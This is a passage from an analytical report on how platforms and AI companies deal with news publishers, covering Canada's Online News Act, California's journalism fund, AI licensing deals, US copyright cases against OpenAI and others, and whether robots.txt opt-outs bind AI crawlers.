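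Compare that result with Google's payment of C$100 million. Google and Meta together took 79 per cent of Canada's C$12.3 billion online advertising market in 2021, or about C$9.7 billion. If Google's part was C$6 billion, then, leaving costs aside, the payment would be worth making only if removing news from search lost Google more than about 1.7 per cent of that revenue. A loss of that size should have been visible in so large a test. If the European result held for Canada, Google would be paying more than news earns it in advertising.

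There are good reasons to doubt the test captured everything. Google designed it, chose what to measure and published the result while bargaining with European publishers over payment, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. French magazine publishers obtained a court order that kept the test out of France. The test also hid only results from EU press publishers, so users could still find other sources on the same events. Ten weeks may be too short for people to change search engines, particularly if they haven't been told that results are missing. A public withdrawal would also draw press coverage, anger politicians and give Bing an opening, and a quiet test on 1% of users can't reproduce those effects. Google may be paying to avoid them.

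Canada was a more demanding test for Meta, because the block covered a whole country, made headlines and has lasted more than three years. Meta evidently prefers blocking news to paying for it. News may still be valuable to Meta, since paying in one country encourages others to ask. Suppose that news earned Meta C$40 million a year in Canada and the law would have cost it C$30 million. Considering Canada alone, Meta would gain C$10 million a year by keeping news. But if keeping news added a one-in-five chance of similar laws elsewhere, at a net cost of C$100 million a year, the expected cost would be C$20 million a year, and blocking news would be cheaper.

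### California took a fund instead of a law

The California Journalism Preservation Act would have made large platforms pay news publishers a share of their advertising revenue. It passed the state assembly by 46 votes to 6 in 2023. Google and other companies argued that it would mostly enrich hedge funds and big media groups, and Meta threatened to block news in the state if it became law. In April 2024 Google began hiding links to Californian news sites from a small share of users in the state, calling this a test.

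That August, the bill's sponsor dropped it in return for a five-year deal that its backers valued at nearly $250 million. Under the deal, the state promised $70 million and Google $55 million for a newsroom fund, while Meta promised nothing. Most of the remaining money was for an AI programme and for journalism grants that Google was already making.

The first instalment was to be $30 million from the state and $15 million from Google. In 2025, before any newsroom had received money from the fund, the governor cut the state's share to $10 million because of a budget shortfall, and Google agreed to match it. This reduced the first year's total from $45 million to $20 million. Publishers could not insist on the original sum, because the deal gave them no right to it and the bill that had produced it was gone. A deal made under the threat of a bill is likely to shrink once the threat is lifted,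 and this one did, although the state's budget shortfall prompted the first cut.

### South Africa and Britain used competition powers

South Africa's Competition Commission opened an inquiry into digital platforms and the media in 2023. Its provisional report, in February 2025, proposed that Google pay news publishers 300 to 500 million rand a year for three to five years. The final report, in November 2025, contained a package that Google had agreed to, worth 688 million rand over five years. That is about 138 million rand a year, less than half the lowest figure in the provisional report. The package covers payments for content, as well as training and support for small and community outlets. The commission can impose remedies after such an inquiry, subject to appeal, so its provisional proposal was a credible threat. Google settled at a price it could accept, so it never had to decide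 whether to withdraw.

Britain started by regulating platforms' conduct rather than requiring payment. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to set conduct requirements, which are rules tailored to one powerful company, and to fine a company that breaks them up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA made Google's search business eligible for such requirements in October 2025. In January 2026 it began consulting on a requirement that publishers be able to keep their content out of Google's AI summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results. At that stage, the proposal did not bind Google.

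Such a rule would let publishers refuse one use of their articles without refusing others, which French publishers could not do when Google used their articles for its chatbot. Publishers could then ask to be paid for that use. They might still earn little, because Google can write its summaries from the articles of whichever publishers agree.

### Trade talks and the Canadian law in 2026

In late 2026, the Online News Act was still in force with its text unchanged, and Meta was still blocking news in Canada. *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) identifies trade talks, a case before the CRTC and licensing articles for AI as possible ways out.

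American governments have long defended the country's technology companies abroad, but President Trump has used tariffs to do it. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American firms. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. Meta could reasonably hope that Canada would drop the Online News Act too.

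Canada and Meta were close to an agreement in the summer of 2026 as part of wider trade negotiations, according to a Politico report cited in The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). The report relies on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it. Under the reported terms, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two posts at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. Canada ended the trade talks in August, accusing the White House of late demands that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

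Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico that she hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) interprets this as a pressure tactic, because Meta is unlikely to allow links it has to pay for.

According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a blog post sharply critical of Meta, under the commercial deals Meta would license articles from publishers of its choice for its AI products and pay nothing for links. It is hard to see how this would meet the Act's conditions, which require fair payment for the news the platform itself carries. The government would probably have to change the regulations or the Act. It would also struggle to collect C$100 million a year from Google when its exemption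 expires in 2029 if Meta had received an exemption for almost nothing.

Publishers and unions are trying to prevent this. *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift* (Legree, 2026) reported in August that the newspaper lobby had met the minister's office and saw no sign of a retreat. A parliamentary committee has urged the government to uphold the Act in trade negotiations. Unifor, the union that represents many Canadian journalists, told Miller in a letter of 2 December that any deal with Meta worth less than Google's C$100 million would be a step backwards (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

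The government's own enthusiasm has faded. Miller said in November that the Online News Act and a related law on streaming services had not worked as quickly as he had hoped. The law professor Michael Geist, a persistent critic of both laws, thinks ministers have already moved on. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts about C$1.5 billion of new or renewed public money for culture and news in the 2026 budget, including roughly C$500 million in tax credits for journalists' wages. Taxpayers would be funding journalism that the Act was meant to make platforms fund.

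Trade pressure acts on the government rather than on the bargain between platform and publisher. A ministry weighing C$100 million for newsrooms against tariffs on its country's main exports has a strong reason to give way, and a platform that expects this has a reason to wait. But the pressure does not always succeed. In August 2026, the same month Canada left the talks, Australia passed its charge despite warnings of American retaliation.

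### What made leaving cheap

Most importantly, a platform owed money only if it carried news, as in Spain, so it could avoid paying by removing news. Counting links as well as extracts made this problem worse, because a platform could not reduce its bill by showing less of each article.

The Act also had no equivalent of the French order that required Google to keep displaying articles during negotiations. Canadian legislators would have found such an order harder to justify against Meta, because requiring a company to carry news that is worth little to it resembles a tax.

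Uncertainty about the cost had the same effect. When Meta left, it could estimate the cost of leaving from its own data, but nobody could tell it what staying would cost. Google faced the same uncertainty, but it had more to lose from leaving and could wait until the government replaced an open-ended liability with a fixed sum. Because the Canadian law applied automatically, platforms also couldn't sign some deals to avoid designation, as they had in Australia. The Canadian exemption required agreements that would satisfy a regulator.

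Meta's exit may prove incomplete. MediaPolicy.ca complains that Meta lets minor outlets post stories by the Canadian Press news agency every day. By 21 November 2026, the CRTC had been considering a legal challenge over this for 290 days. If the regulator decides that these posts, or the screenshots, count as making news available, Meta will have to negotiate with Canadian publishers unless it polices its services much more strictly or a trade deal exempts it first.

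## Why did AI companies sign licences with news publishers, and what do the licences bind them to?

In July 2023 OpenAI agreed to pay the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, for part of its text archive, though no bargaining law obliged it to. The Australian and Canadian laws cover search engines and social networks. Before the deal, AI companies had mostly taken news articles from the open web without asking. Since then, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and others have signed contracts with many publishers, while other publishers have sued.

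AI companies use articles in two ways. In training, a developer builds a model from vast amounts of text, and the model can later answer questions from what it learned. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches text to answer a particular question. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes how ChatGPT turns a question, such as one about an approaching hurricane, into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then requests the pages that look useful and writes an answer from them, with links to its sources. OpenAI added the feature in early 2023 because a trained model has no information about events after its training data ends.

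### The main deals

Axel Springer gave in to Google over snippets in 2014 but secured a paid licence from OpenAI in December 2023. ChatGPT could summarise the publisher's articles, including some that only subscribers could read, and would link to the originals. Press reports described a one-off payment for the archive and a larger yearly fee for new articles. News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, and its own *Wall Street Journal* put the value at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services.

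The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In May 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The trade magazine Press Gazette keeps a running list of such deals, *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), which includes several from the first half of 2026.

| Deal | What the company may use the articles for | Reported payment |
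|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, 2023 | Training, on part of the archive | Undisclosed, with access to OpenAI's technology |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, 2023 | Training, and summaries with links | One-off sum for the archive, yearly fee for new articles |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Training and answers, from old and new articles | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Training, and summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20–25 million a year |
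| Reach and Amazon, 2026 | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa | According to use |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Meta's AI products | Up to $50 million a year |

Even the large deals cover little of what journalism costs. According to its chief executive, the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 per work. Amazon's fee comes to between $40 and $50 per work.

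### What the contracts commit the companies to

The companies have published almost none of the text of these contracts, so outsiders know them from announcements, leaks and lawsuits. The contracts rate high on obligation, one of the scales used by Abbott and colleagues, because a publisher can sue over a breach. Outsiders can't rate them on precision, another of the scales, though it matters a great deal in several places.

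A developer that has trained a model partly on a newspaper's archive cannot easily remove what the model learned, short of building it again without the archive. When a licence expires, the publisher can stop the company fetching new articles, but the old model still works. A five-year licence for both training and retrieval therefore gives the company five years of retrieval and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, indefinite use of any model built in that time. No public report of these deals mentions a duty to retire such models.

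A publisher negotiating a renewal can therefore withhold little besides new articles and perhaps permission to train future models. That gives it a reason to charge separately for its archive and to ask for most of that money upfront, as Axel Springer reportedly did.

Payment by use carries different risks from a fixed fee. The AI start-up ProRata shares half its revenue among publishers according to how often their articles contribute to its answers, as Digiday explains. If it earned $2 million in a month, publishers would receive $1 million, and one whose articles accounted for 3 per cent of the use would get $30,000 of that. Under a fixed fee, an AI company can use the articles as often as it likes at no extra cost, whereas a charge for each use gives it a reason to answer from free sources when they are good enough.

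The AI company also does the counting, so a publisher needs a right to inspect the records. By Malcomson's reasoning, a company is more tempted to breach a contract when the breach might go unnoticed. Whether publishers have obtained such rights is not public.

Credits for an AI company's services can make a deal look bigger than it is. Suppose a contract pays $50 million a year, including $10 million in credits, and the publisher would otherwise have bought $4 million of those services. The contract is then worth $44 million a year to the publisher. The credits also cost the AI company less than their face value and encourage the newsroom to depend on the company.

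A contract that guarantees credit and a link to the source may still bring publishers few readers. The publishers suing OpenAI quote an estimate by the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that in June 2025 Google collected 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a site and OpenAI collected 1,500. Pages gathered for training inflate OpenAI's figure, so it doesn't measure how often people click on links in ChatGPT's answers.

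Some contracts also settle claims over past use. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, Tobitt reports. OpenAI presumably paid partly to end the lawsuit and partly for future use, but the split is private. Publishers that signed without suing may also have given up claims.

An older licence shows that written terms can have little effect when nobody checks compliance. OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which a research consortium distributed for non-commercial work on language. The Times now cites this in its lawsuit. If OpenAI used the collection to build commercial models, the non-commercial restriction had no visible effect until lawyers could demand internal records.

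Secrecy hurts small publishers most. A regional newspaper offered $200,000 can't tell whether a similar paper got $2 million, whereas the AI company knows what it pays everyone. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether any of these deals is exclusive.

### What American courts have decided

AI companies' main defence against copyright claims in the United States is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

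In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence in a case brought by Thomson Reuters. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool. The tool didn't generate text, so the ruling is an imperfect guide to cases about chatbots. Ross appealed, and the trade group News/Media Alliance (2025) filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the decision.

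In June 2025, two Californian judges ruled the other way on chatbots within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He also accepted that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could buy printed books and scan them. But he held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million books from pirate websites to keep in a permanent library.

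Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or $375 million to $75 billion for the roughly 500,000 books in the case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that had bought every book would have owed the authors nothing more for training on it. The $1.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to what a licence to train is worth, although it did show other developers that using pirated text could be expensive.

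In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued presented little evidence of harm. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs might win by showing that AI-generated works had flooded the market and reduced sales of the originals, even if the AI-generated works copied none of their wording. Lawyers call this market dilution. Alsup had dismissed the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books.

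These are all decisions by trial judges, and other courts can disagree with them.

### The OpenAI case in New York

The most closely watched dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing authors' and publishers' suits against OpenAI in a single proceeding. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers, including the New York Times, each asked him to decide central questions without a trial. Axios, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) that he was expected to rule within months.

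OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that nobody owns facts and that ChatGPT almost never repeats articles word for word. An expert hired by OpenAI searched 20 million conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. The longest passages in the evidence were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts found similar rates. OpenAI says that when those experts tried to extract articles, using more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models unavailable to ordinary users, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works.

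That is strong evidence against the claim that people use ChatGPT to read old newspapers for free. It is less relevant to the publishers' main worry, which is that readers won't need an article if ChatGPT gives them its content in fresh wording. An economist working for OpenAI compared individuals' browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no loss of visits to the publishers' sites. He had too little data to do this for the two smallest plaintiffs, *The Intercept* and the Center for Investigative Reporting. OpenAI also points out that the Times has more subscribers than ever, but the Times is one of the strongest news brands in the world and is not representative of local papers.

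Unsealed messages suggest that people inside OpenAI saw the danger to publishers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This is an executive's opinion rather than a measure of lost sales, but it is awkward for a company that denies any substitution. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, thought the unsealed material could strengthen publishers in licensing talks.

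In response to the Californian rulings, the Times argues that the authors who sued there did not show that AI products competed with their books. It also argues that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind him. The US government has backed OpenAI in a brief that is only advice to the judge. This is apparently the first time it has taken a position in the wave of AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

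The sums at stake depend partly on whether statutory damages are counted per article, as the publishers want, or per newspaper issue. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. If OpenAI had infringed all of them, the minimum of $750 an article would come to about $4.5 billion. A daily newspaper produces about 35,000 issues in that time, and $750 for each would come to about $26 million. OpenAI disputes that it used close to all the articles, but a ruling on how to count them could still greatly change what it would pay to settle.

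### Do the licences prove that a market exists?

A licence an AI company signs with one publisher can help another publisher in court. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the work, and the publishers say that AI companies have deprived them of licence fees. That argument requires a market in which such fees are normal. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist.

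In a separate motion against the authors, OpenAI (2026) calls the argument circular, because if a use is fair, nobody needs a licence for it, so an unpaid fee can't make it unfair. Both Californian judges accepted this. OpenAI adds that a market for training licences makes little economic sense, because each work is a tiny part of the training data and negotiating for it would cost more than the work adds.

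*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that licences bought for access to text, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a broader market for training. That seems right for a contract that mainly delivers a live feed, but less convincing for one that expressly permits training, as Amazon's with the Times does. A court would need to see the price of each permission, which the parties usually keep secret and may never have worked out.

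This gives AI companies a reason to be careful about what they call a deal. Tobitt notes that Google's first AI agreements with publishers, announced in December 2025, "do not talk about licensing". Google described them as an extension of existing partnerships, most of which fall under News Showcase. Google may have found it easier to add to contracts it already had, but the wording also avoids conceding that AI use requires permission.

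### Wikimedia asks for a different rule on retrieval

On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It also argues that copying a page from a website should not by itself count as a use of the work under copyright law. Rijo points out that this contradicts the publishers' claim that OpenAI is liable for collecting their articles.

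On 6 November Stein accepted Wikimedia's brief among 56 outside briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). A week earlier OpenAI had published extracts from 20 briefs that supported its side and left out Wikimedia's, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Whether retrieval is fair use matters particularly to Wikimedia, because the conditions of Wikipedia's licence, such as credit, are legally binding only on a copier who needs the licence. If retrieval is fair use, AI companies can ignore those conditions. Wikimedia wants a ruling that it isn't, which would require OpenAI to follow the conditions or stop using the text this way. That ruling would strengthen Wikimedia's claim to credit but wouldn't let it charge for the text.

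The same ruling would support a newspaper's demand for money. OpenAI replies that its retrieval feature takes only facts from articles and links to them. It also says that in more than 96 per cent of the alleged infringements ChatGPT received only a short Bing snippet and never requested the article. That may protect most individual uses, but not those in which ChatGPT did fetch the page, where its answer is most likely to replace the article. OpenAI also argues that publishers who had not blocked its crawler gave implied consent to the copying.

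The possible rulings would have different effects on licences:

| Ruling | Licences for training | Licences for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Both uses are fair | Companies pay mainly for text they cannot lawfully reach | Companies pay for speed, reliability and access to paywalled articles |
| Training is fair, retrieval is not | As above | Companies need permission, so publishers can set a price or refuse |
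| Neither use is fair | Companies owe damages for the past and need permission for new models | Companies need permission |

Publishers would still have some bargaining power if courts ruled that both uses are fair, though PPC Land thinks such a ruling would remove it in every negotiation. Large companies pay Wikimedia for dependable access to text that is already free. A newspaper can also sell access to articles behind its paywall, which fair use doesn't oblige it to open. But publishers whose articles are all free to read would lose most of what they have to sell.

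### Insurance, fresh text or exclusive sources?

AI companies had a legal reason to sign even before a court had ruled. Suppose a developer trained on 100,000 of a publisher's articles, would owe $750 for each if it lost in court, and puts its chance of losing at 30 per cent. The expected award is $22.5 million, and if a defence costs $10 million, the developer would pay up to $32.5 million for a licence that also ends the claim. If an appeals court then ruled for AI companies and cut the developer's chance of losing to 2 per cent, the expected award would fall to $1.5 million and the publisher would probably not sue.

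*Folha*'s settlement fits this account, as does the lack of large training licences for small websites that could not afford to sue. Meta's behaviour fits less well. It won *Kadrey* in June 2025 but still agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. Chhabria's hints about news may have worried Meta, since he thought the news market was more vulnerable to harm from AI than others. But if the licence were insurance against lawsuits, its price would normally fall after a court victory, and Meta's was about the same as OpenAI's two years before.

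Meta's need for current information probably explains more. In the same period, Meta refused to renew its French contracts and kept blocking news in Canada. It evidently considers news worth little in a feed but much more in an AI assistant, which needs today's results to answer a question about today's election. Most of the contracts Tobitt lists include the right to use articles when answering users. The newer ones that set payment by use make little sense for training, which happens before anyone asks a question.

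The size of training sets also suggests that AI companies need publishers' current news more than their archives. OpenAI says that it trains its models on up to tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Six million Times articles of about 1,000 tokens each would make 6 billion, or 0.06 per cent of 10 trillion. Well-edited text may improve a model more than its share of the tokens implies, and OpenAI did make the effort to get the Times collection. But few single archives are large enough that a model would be much worse without them, while a chatbot that cannot open a newspaper's report on this morning's verdict has no close substitute for it.

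AI companies pay for fresh text when a publisher can withhold it, with a paywall or by blocking crawlers, or when a lawsuit over retrieval looks dangerous. Otherwise they can fetch public pages for free and argue that the law allows it. Many of these contracts therefore give the company both fresh text and protection against lawsuits.

Competition for exclusive sources is the least supported explanation. News Corp sold its articles to both OpenAI and Meta, so at least the largest seller kept the right to sell again. Baker and colleagues' model shows why a publisher might prefer that. In the earlier example, an archive was worth 12 to one platform and 8 to a rival, and a publisher that could sell to only one of them received 10. If it can sell to both and splits the gain equally with each, it receives 6 from one and 4 from the other, the same total of 10, and its articles remain available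 to more readers. An exclusive deal earns the publisher more only if the buyer places extra value on shutting out the rival. Amazon may have valued having access to the Times when OpenAI did not, but the Times' lawsuit had already produced that advantage, regardless of the contract's terms.

### Publishers who sue, and publishers with no offer

By Tobitt's count, publishers had brought about a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against Perplexity, an AI search company, by June 2026. The plaintiffs include Encyclopaedia Britannica, CNN and a body that represents Danish media. The Times is suing three AI companies but licenses its content to Amazon, which suggests it objects to the price and terms of AI use rather than to the use itself.

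The Times reported spending nearly $11 million on its AI litigation in 2024 alone. The vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Some smaller publishers have sued anyway, often together. In June 2026 a group of mostly independent newspapers, many family-owned, sued OpenAI and Microsoft and warned of "a death knell for local journalism" (Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026)).

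Marketplaces and standard contracts are meant to reach publishers that AI companies do not approach themselves. The News/Media Alliance has a deal with ProRata and has negotiated a template with the AI company Bria that each member can choose to sign. Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, lets publishers post their payment terms for AI use in a common format. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set terms and are paid by use. These schemes reduce the cost of reaching a deal, which OpenAI gives as a reason why training licences cannot work at scale, but they do not oblige any AI company to buy. ProRata offers publishers a generous half of its revenue, but the company is small and hundreds of publishers divide that half, so each receives little.

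Google can press publishers harder than other AI companies can, because publishers depend on its search engine for readers. Documents from the US government's antitrust case over search, which Bloomberg reported in 2025, showed that Google had considered letting publishers keep their articles out of AI answers while staying in search results, but had decided against it. In September 2025 Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google, alleging that the company in effect required publishers to supply material for AI summaries as a condition of appearing in search. Google rejected the claim and said that its summaries send readers to a wider range of sites.

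Google has less need than OpenAI to offer publishers a licence, because a publisher that turns down Google on these terms could lose most of its search traffic, while one that turns down OpenAI loses a fee and perhaps a few visitors. The French competition authority had already fined Google for a similar link between search and its chatbot, and in December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

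## Can a request that crawlers stay away become binding?

A publisher with no licence and no money for a lawsuit can still ask AI companies to leave its pages alone. The usual way is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Suppose a newspaper wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, except from its press releases. It would write:

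```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it, and it remained an unofficial standard until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, formalised it. The IETF's *RFC 9309* sets out rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, robots.txt is fairly precise but creates no obligation, and no third party has authority to settle disputes about it.

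### Why search engines had more reason to comply

Most site owners wanted search engines to list them because listings brought readers, so they closed only a few folders to crawlers. A search engine lost little by respecting those limits and risked a complete block if it ignored them.

A training crawler sends no readers back, so site owners have less reason to let it in. If a site refuses it completely, its operator gains nothing by obeying, now or later, so v in the relational contract is zero. Any gain from ignoring the file is then an incentive to do so.

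Disguise makes it safer for a crawler's operator to ignore a site's request to stay away. The operator chooses the name by which the crawler identifies itself, and can use that of an ordinary browser. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the report. By Malcomson's reasoning, if sites notice only one breach in ten, the temptation to breach is ten times as strong as if they noticed every one.

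### How many sites refuse

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, examined the sites behind widely used collections of training text. In April 2023 almost none of that text came from sites whose robots.txt restricted AI crawlers. A year later the share was more than 5 per cent overall, and more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites.

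The refusals are still concentrated among popular sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), which covers the million most popular websites in August and September 2025, found that GPTBot was fully blocked on 10.6 per cent of them, but on 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that just under 60 per cent of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, against fewer than 10 per cent of top retailers. Shops presumably hope that chatbots will recommend their products, whereas newspapers have more to fear from chatbots summarising their stories.

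Some sites refuse AI crawlers without naming them. Of the 11,100 landing pages that the scraping company Zyte checked for its *State of Web Access 2026*, 12.7 per cent named AI crawlers in a refusal and another 27.2 per cent refused all bots by default.

### How many crawlers comply

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that in early tests on the researchers' own servers, most AI companies obeyed robots.txt, but some crawlers, including some of Meta's, did not.

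*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites between February and March 2025. The researchers posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The 130 bots that identified themselves complied less as the rules became stricter, which fits the idea that a crawler has least reason to obey a full refusal. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

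Search-engine crawlers were among the least compliant groups, which seems to contradict the usual history, but this is weak evidence about Google. The group includes every search engine, and by far the busiest of them in the sample was YisouSpider, a Chinese crawler. Some scrapers also use a well-behaved bot's name, which makes that bot look less compliant than it is. Others pose as human readers and are left out of the count of named bots, so overall compliance looks better than it is.

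TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots, has the longest series of measurements, but it stands to gain from alarming results. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30 per cent by the fourth quarter and that ChatGPT had the worst record. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15 per cent of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). That figure covers one type of bot on one continent, so it does not show that behaviour improved.

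*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties tracked by the firm ScalePost, and that only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. This share is less worrying than it looks, because a crawler need not reread the file before every page. It amounts to about 1.5 million checks, or up to 1,000 a day for each property on average, which is plenty if the crawlers then do what the file says.

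Some of the apparent disobedience reflects disagreement about what robots.txt covers. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the file may not apply to the bot that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks for something (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). The argument is that a person started the visit, so much of what TollBit counts as bypassing breaks no rule. Publishers have little reason to accept this, since these visits supply material for answers that may replace their articles. Such fetches grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

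### American courts: a sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, tried to give robots.txt legal force in its suit against OpenAI. American law prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure and that GPTBot had circumvented it.

On 15 December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the New York Times case, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim. He compared the robots.txt file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler could reach the pages just by "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). Ziff Davis asked to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of the file, but Stein refused because they would not have changed the outcome, according to ChatGPT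 Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025). Under his reasoning, a site that requires a password or payment may have a better chance, because a crawler has to do something to get past those.

Contract law looks no more promising. Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because the claim protected essentially the same rights as copyright, and federal copyright law displaces such state claims (Loeb & Loeb, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). A publisher that called robots.txt a contract would probably face the same objection, and would also have to show that the crawler's operator had agreed to it.

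Robots.txt has had legal effect in the United States before, but in favour of the company doing the copying. Crawlers may ignore an opt-out, but an owner's failure to use one can still count against the owner. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author complained about the copies of his pages that Google stored and showed to users. The court held that he had in effect permitted this, because he knew how to opt out and had not done so. OpenAI now makes a similar argument about publishers that never blocked its crawler.

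### Locks and tolls

A site can block crawlers instead of relying on a request. Cloudflare and similar companies sit between a website and its visitors, so they can turn away a crawler before it reaches the site. They also see the same crawler on many sites, which helps them recognize crawlers that disguise themselves.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 24.8 per cent of reputable news sites appeared to block requests sent under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. Default settings may matter more than publishers' individual choices. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now blocks bots it classifies as AI agents on pages with advertising, unless the owner of a new site chooses otherwise.

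Blocking crawlers also lets publishers charge for access. Cloudflare introduced a trial of "pay per crawl" in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and a code that means "payment required". The crawler's operator can accept the price and repeat the request, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. TollBit offers a similar paywall. Sites sent bots to its payment page about 360 per cent more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, but that growth reflects publishers' efforts more than AI companies' willingness to pay.

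AI companies can avoid these tolls. Scrapers can pose as home users, as they do at Wikimedia, and companies can buy pages from third-party scrapers or take them from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

Google is even harder to block, because the same crawler supplies both its search engine and its AI products. A site can disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt to ask Google not to train Gemini on its pages, but no crawler uses that name, so a network cannot block it. The site's owner has to trust Google to honour the request.

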